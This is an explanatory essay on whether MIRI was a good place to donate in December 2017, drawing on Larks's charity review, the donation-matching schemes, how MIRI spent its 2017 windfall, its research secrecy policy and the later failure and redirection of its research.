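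## Was MIRI a good place to give in December 2017?

Shortly before Christmas, while the fundraiser was still running, Larks published *2017 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which tried to answer this question for donors. Larks is a pseudonymous writer outside MIRI who reviews AI safety organisations every year. The review doesn't discuss the cryptocurrency gifts, and Larks couldn't have known that MIRI would raise twice its highest target.

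### How Larks compared the organisations

Larks read the papers each organisation had produced in 2017 and weighed them against its budget. This gives a rough idea of how much good research an organisation has produced per dollar. Donors need to know how much the next dollar will achieve, so Larks also looked for reasons it might achieve more or less than the average. In the previous year's review, *2017 AI risk literature review and charity*, Larks had asked whether researchers with no interest in safety would have written each paper anyway, and this question mattered a lot to the 2017 verdict on MIRI.

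The method has limits, most of which Larks admitted. It favours older organisations over new ones whose value lies in the future. It mostly leaves out outreach and workshops, because it is hard to tell who deserves credit for their effects. One year of papers is also a noisy measure of a research group, and some papers were too technical for Larks to judge. Larks called one MIRI paper impressive but admitted to not really understanding it.

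Larks also had fewer organizations to choose from than the title suggests. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked Larks to leave it out, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley wasn't looking for more money.

Larks had been a Summer Fellow at MIRI, under its old name, and had donated to it. Larks also had friends at MIRI and most of the other organisations, but not at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies AI and other threats to civilisation. Larks suggested that readers worried about bias give GCRI extra weight.

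### The case for and against MIRI

Larks's main argument for MIRI was that hardly anyone else would do its research on agent foundations, even among people motivated by AI safety. Larks saw the work as a long-shot bet that MIRI was right about the strategic situation, in which case MIRI was "basically irreplaceable".

MIRI's published work was less impressive in 2017, which was something of a "down year" for its papers. Larks liked some of them, including one by Andrew Critch about two people with different beliefs who have to agree on what an AI should value. But several mainly explained older results more clearly, and none was as important as the 2016 paper on logical induction. Larks had endorsed MIRI the year before in large part because of that paper, and wouldn't give credit for it twice.

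When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed to a series of posts on its online research forum. One group posed and solved a problem about how agents in a game can form stable models of each other. Larks treated these as work in progress and did not yet give MIRI credit for them.

Larks granted that MIRI could reasonably reply that academic publishing is very inefficient and that MIRI exists partly to do what universities can't. But Larks thought researchers who skip peer review should still write their results up as papers, because otherwise outsiders can't evaluate the results and newcomers can't learn from them. Readers who disagreed would find MIRI much more productive, and might even conclude its research had sped up.

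MIRI later graded its own public research on a scale where 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable. The table combines the grades from MIRI's reviews of 2017 and 2018.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| World-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | New, no grade | 2 |

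The grades partly support Larks. Progress on world-models, the area that includes logical induction, fell sharply in 2017, but progress in the other two areas did not, and MIRI's grade for robust delegation was three points higher than it had predicted. The 2018 grades are harder to interpret because MIRI kept more of its research private that year than it had expected. MIRI warned readers not to treat them as a measure of its overall progress.

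Larks decided to make significant donations to MIRI and GCRI, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. The post hid this final decision in rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so that readers could make up their own minds first.

Budget size helps explain the split. MIRI was spending about $1.9 million a year, GCRI about $117,000 and AI Impacts about $60,000. The money MIRI raised in December 2017 would have covered GCRI's spending for 21 years. GCRI couldn't have used that much quickly, but a gift of a few thousand dollars was far more likely to change what it could do than what MIRI could do.

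### Would a gift to MIRI bring in other money?

Larks considered two ways a dollar given to MIRI might be worth more than a dollar. The first was Open Philanthropy's plan to fund about half of MIRI's budget. If Open Philanthropy paid half of whatever MIRI spent, every dollar from someone else would bring in another dollar, much like a matching donation.

Larks noted "game-theoretic problems" with this argument but didn't spell them out. One is that donors may hold back because they expect Open Philanthropy to rescue an organisation it values, while Open Philanthropy may give less if it sees others being generous. Open Philanthropy had also already fixed its grant for three years, so a gift in December 2017 could only affect what it gave beyond that grant.

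Open Philanthropy's support did rise with MIRI's budget. It gave $4.38 million in 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). That was about 60% of what MIRI spent that year. A donor who counted on a match in 2017 would have been roughly right, though we don't know how much of the increase was due to other people's donations.

Donors who trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment could also treat its grant as a good sign. But the grant made MIRI's budget larger, and Larks pointed out that this was a reason to give elsewhere if extra money does less good once a charity already has several million dollars. MIRI's growth plan showed that it didn't expect diminishing returns.

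The second possible multiplier was the poker players' Matching Challenge. Larks thought the match was "somewhat plausibly" counterfactual, meaning that MIRI might not get the matching money without the donor's gift. Larks said $1 million was available, but MIRI could receive at most $300,000.

A commenter objected to Larks's decision to split the money. Gifts to MIRI were matched, unlike gifts to GCRI, so it seemed better to give only to MIRI now and only to GCRI next time. Suppose a donor has $1,000 a year for two years, and only gifts to MIRI in the first year are matched. If the donor splits the money equally each year, MIRI gets $1,500 and GCRI gets $1,000. If the donor gives everything to MIRI the first year and everything to GCRI the second, MIRI gets $2,000 and GCRI still gets $1,000.

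The arithmetic is right, but there are two problems with applying it here. GCRI would have had to wait a year, and another commenter, who helped run a research centre in Cambridge, believed GCRI had very short funding horizons. MIRI was also part of another match in December 2018, so by the same reasoning the donor would have put GCRI off again.

More importantly, most individual gifts probably didn't increase the matching money MIRI received. Donors used up MIRI's share of the match with at least a week of the campaign left, so if one person had not given, someone else's gift would almost certainly have triggered the same matching money. Larks's readers also had little time to use the match.

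Larks became more critical of such schemes a year later, calling matches tied to one charity "somewhat dishonest" in general, despite having funded at least one. Larks also criticised Open Philanthropy's policy of paying only half, arguing that at best it forces a charity to spend money on finding other donors, who have to do their own research, and at worst it leaves good projects underfunded.

### What MIRI did with the money

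MIRI came close to its goal of adding about ten research staff but spent far more than it had planned. In its 2019 fundraising appeal, it reported that it had eight more research staff than at the end of 2017, with a ninth due to start in February 2020.

| Year | December 2017 plan | Forecast about a year later | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | Just over $3.75M |
| 2019 | $3.5M | $4.8M | About $6M |

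MIRI spent about $9.75 million over the two years, against a plan of $6.3 million. The difference of nearly $3.5 million is more than the 2017 campaign raised.

MIRI (2018) attributed much of the first year's increase to the unexpected donations, which had let it recruit more widely. It ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for programmers and computer scientists. One participant joined full-time that year and four took internships. MIRI also spent about $170,000 more than planned on internships and about $300,000 on securing and renovating a new office. It raised the pay of some staff who had been earning well below market rates.

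Some of this probably worked. MIRI said in 2019 that its new hires typically came through the workshops. The lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", one of MIRI's best-regarded public papers of the period, was Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern who joined the staff in 2019. The paper helped explain how training an AI system could produce a system with goals of its own, and MIRI was very happy with the research that followed from it elsewhere.

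But the figures also suggest that Larks was right to worry about diminishing returns. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, MIRI's research team grew from about 11 people to 19, while its yearly spending rose from $2.1 million to $6 million. Spending per researcher therefore rose from about $190,000 to over $300,000. The comparison is rough, because some of the extra cost came from moving offices and from recruiting people who hadn't started yet. Still, it is evidence that an extra dollar would achieve less than the ones before it.

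MIRI also didn't need the windfall to pay for its original plan. It had $3.1 million at the end of 2016, raised $5.85 million in 2017 and spent $2.1 million, which left about $6.9 million. With two more payments from Open Philanthropy and no other gifts, it could have carried out the whole two-year plan and had about $3 million left at the end of 2019.

MIRI raised $5.1 million in 2018, more than it spent, so its reserves grew again. The main effect of the 2017 campaign in that first year was to make MIRI confident enough to spend more freely.

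In the 2018 review, Larks argued that a year of reserves should normally be enough, partly because a charity with a lot of money in the bank has less need to convince donors of its value. A commenter replied that a charity with one annual fundraiser and a year's reserves would come close to bankruptcy every year. Larks then accepted that 18 months, the figure MIRI had used to set its 2017 targets, might be more reasonable.

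### Research that donors couldn't read

In November 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI said it had been moving in this direction since early 2017.

One of Soares's reasons was that it's hard to predict what else basic ideas about intelligence will make possible. He said a discovery like interval arithmetic, a way of keeping track of rounding errors, would be harmless to publish because it makes calculations more reliable but not faster. But probability theory ended up underlying modern machine learning, and if MIRI's work turned out to be more like that, publishing it could help people build dangerous AI sooner.

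He also thought that secrecy made researchers more productive. Some had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. They would also save the time they spent explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved their support, and he expected MIRI to bear that burden in full. In Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, said it was useful for someone to try this, if only to learn the consequences.

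MIRI lost Larks as a donor partly because of this. Larks didn't want to push researchers into publishing something dangerous for the sake of funding, but couldn't distinguish valuable secret research from a failure to produce anything. MIRI could have let a few large donors see the work and vouch for it, but Larks hadn't heard of it doing so. After giving to MIRI for many years, Larks decided against it in 2018 because of the lack of disclosure, and also cited MIRI's large budget and reserves. Larks gave to GCRI again and to the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead.

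### How the research turned out

In December 2019 Soares said that progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later he wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

The project had tried to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on modern machine learning methods, in which a system learns by making many small adjustments that reduce its errors. Soares wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. MIRI gave up partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the project.

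MIRI continued the agent foundations research that Larks had praised. It named two pieces of this work from 2020 as especially interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a new way of describing the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities you are considering.

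MIRI made a larger change in 2023, when it put policy and communications ahead of research. It had come to think technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It also found the public and policymakers more willing to take the danger seriously than it had expected, especially after ChatGPT's release. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. In 2018 Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to influence the wider field at all, because many others were doing so and MIRI was better at research. MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up several new teams for this strategy.

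### What donors could have known

Donors had none of this information in December 2017, and it would be unfair to judge them by it. MIRI had warned them that most experiments fail, and Larks had called its work a long shot. Long shots usually fail even when they are worth taking, so the failure is only weak evidence that MIRI's work was not worth funding.

Donors also could not have been expected to foresee how secretive MIRI would become. They knew it was keeping its new research private for the time being. But even Larks, who had friends at MIRI and had talked to its staff for the review, understood that the secret research would mostly add to the public work.

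Donors could have noticed that the best evidence for MIRI concerned different research from the kind it wanted to expand. Larks's case, like much of Open Philanthropy's, rested on agent foundations, but the expansion was mainly for the new engineering projects. People who gave because they admired logical induction were therefore mostly funding the engineering work. Larks had even thought an earlier move toward mainstream machine learning was a mistake, and was reassured that MIRI's published work hadn't changed much.

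The date of the gift mattered too. Early in December, MIRI was below its targets and the match was still open, so giving was a reasonable bet for someone who trusted its researchers. By 27 December, MIRI had passed its highest target and used up the match, which strengthened its own suggestion that long-time supporters might consider other projects. The case for sending MIRI another $1,000 was by then much weaker for a donor who was also considering a group as small as GCRI.
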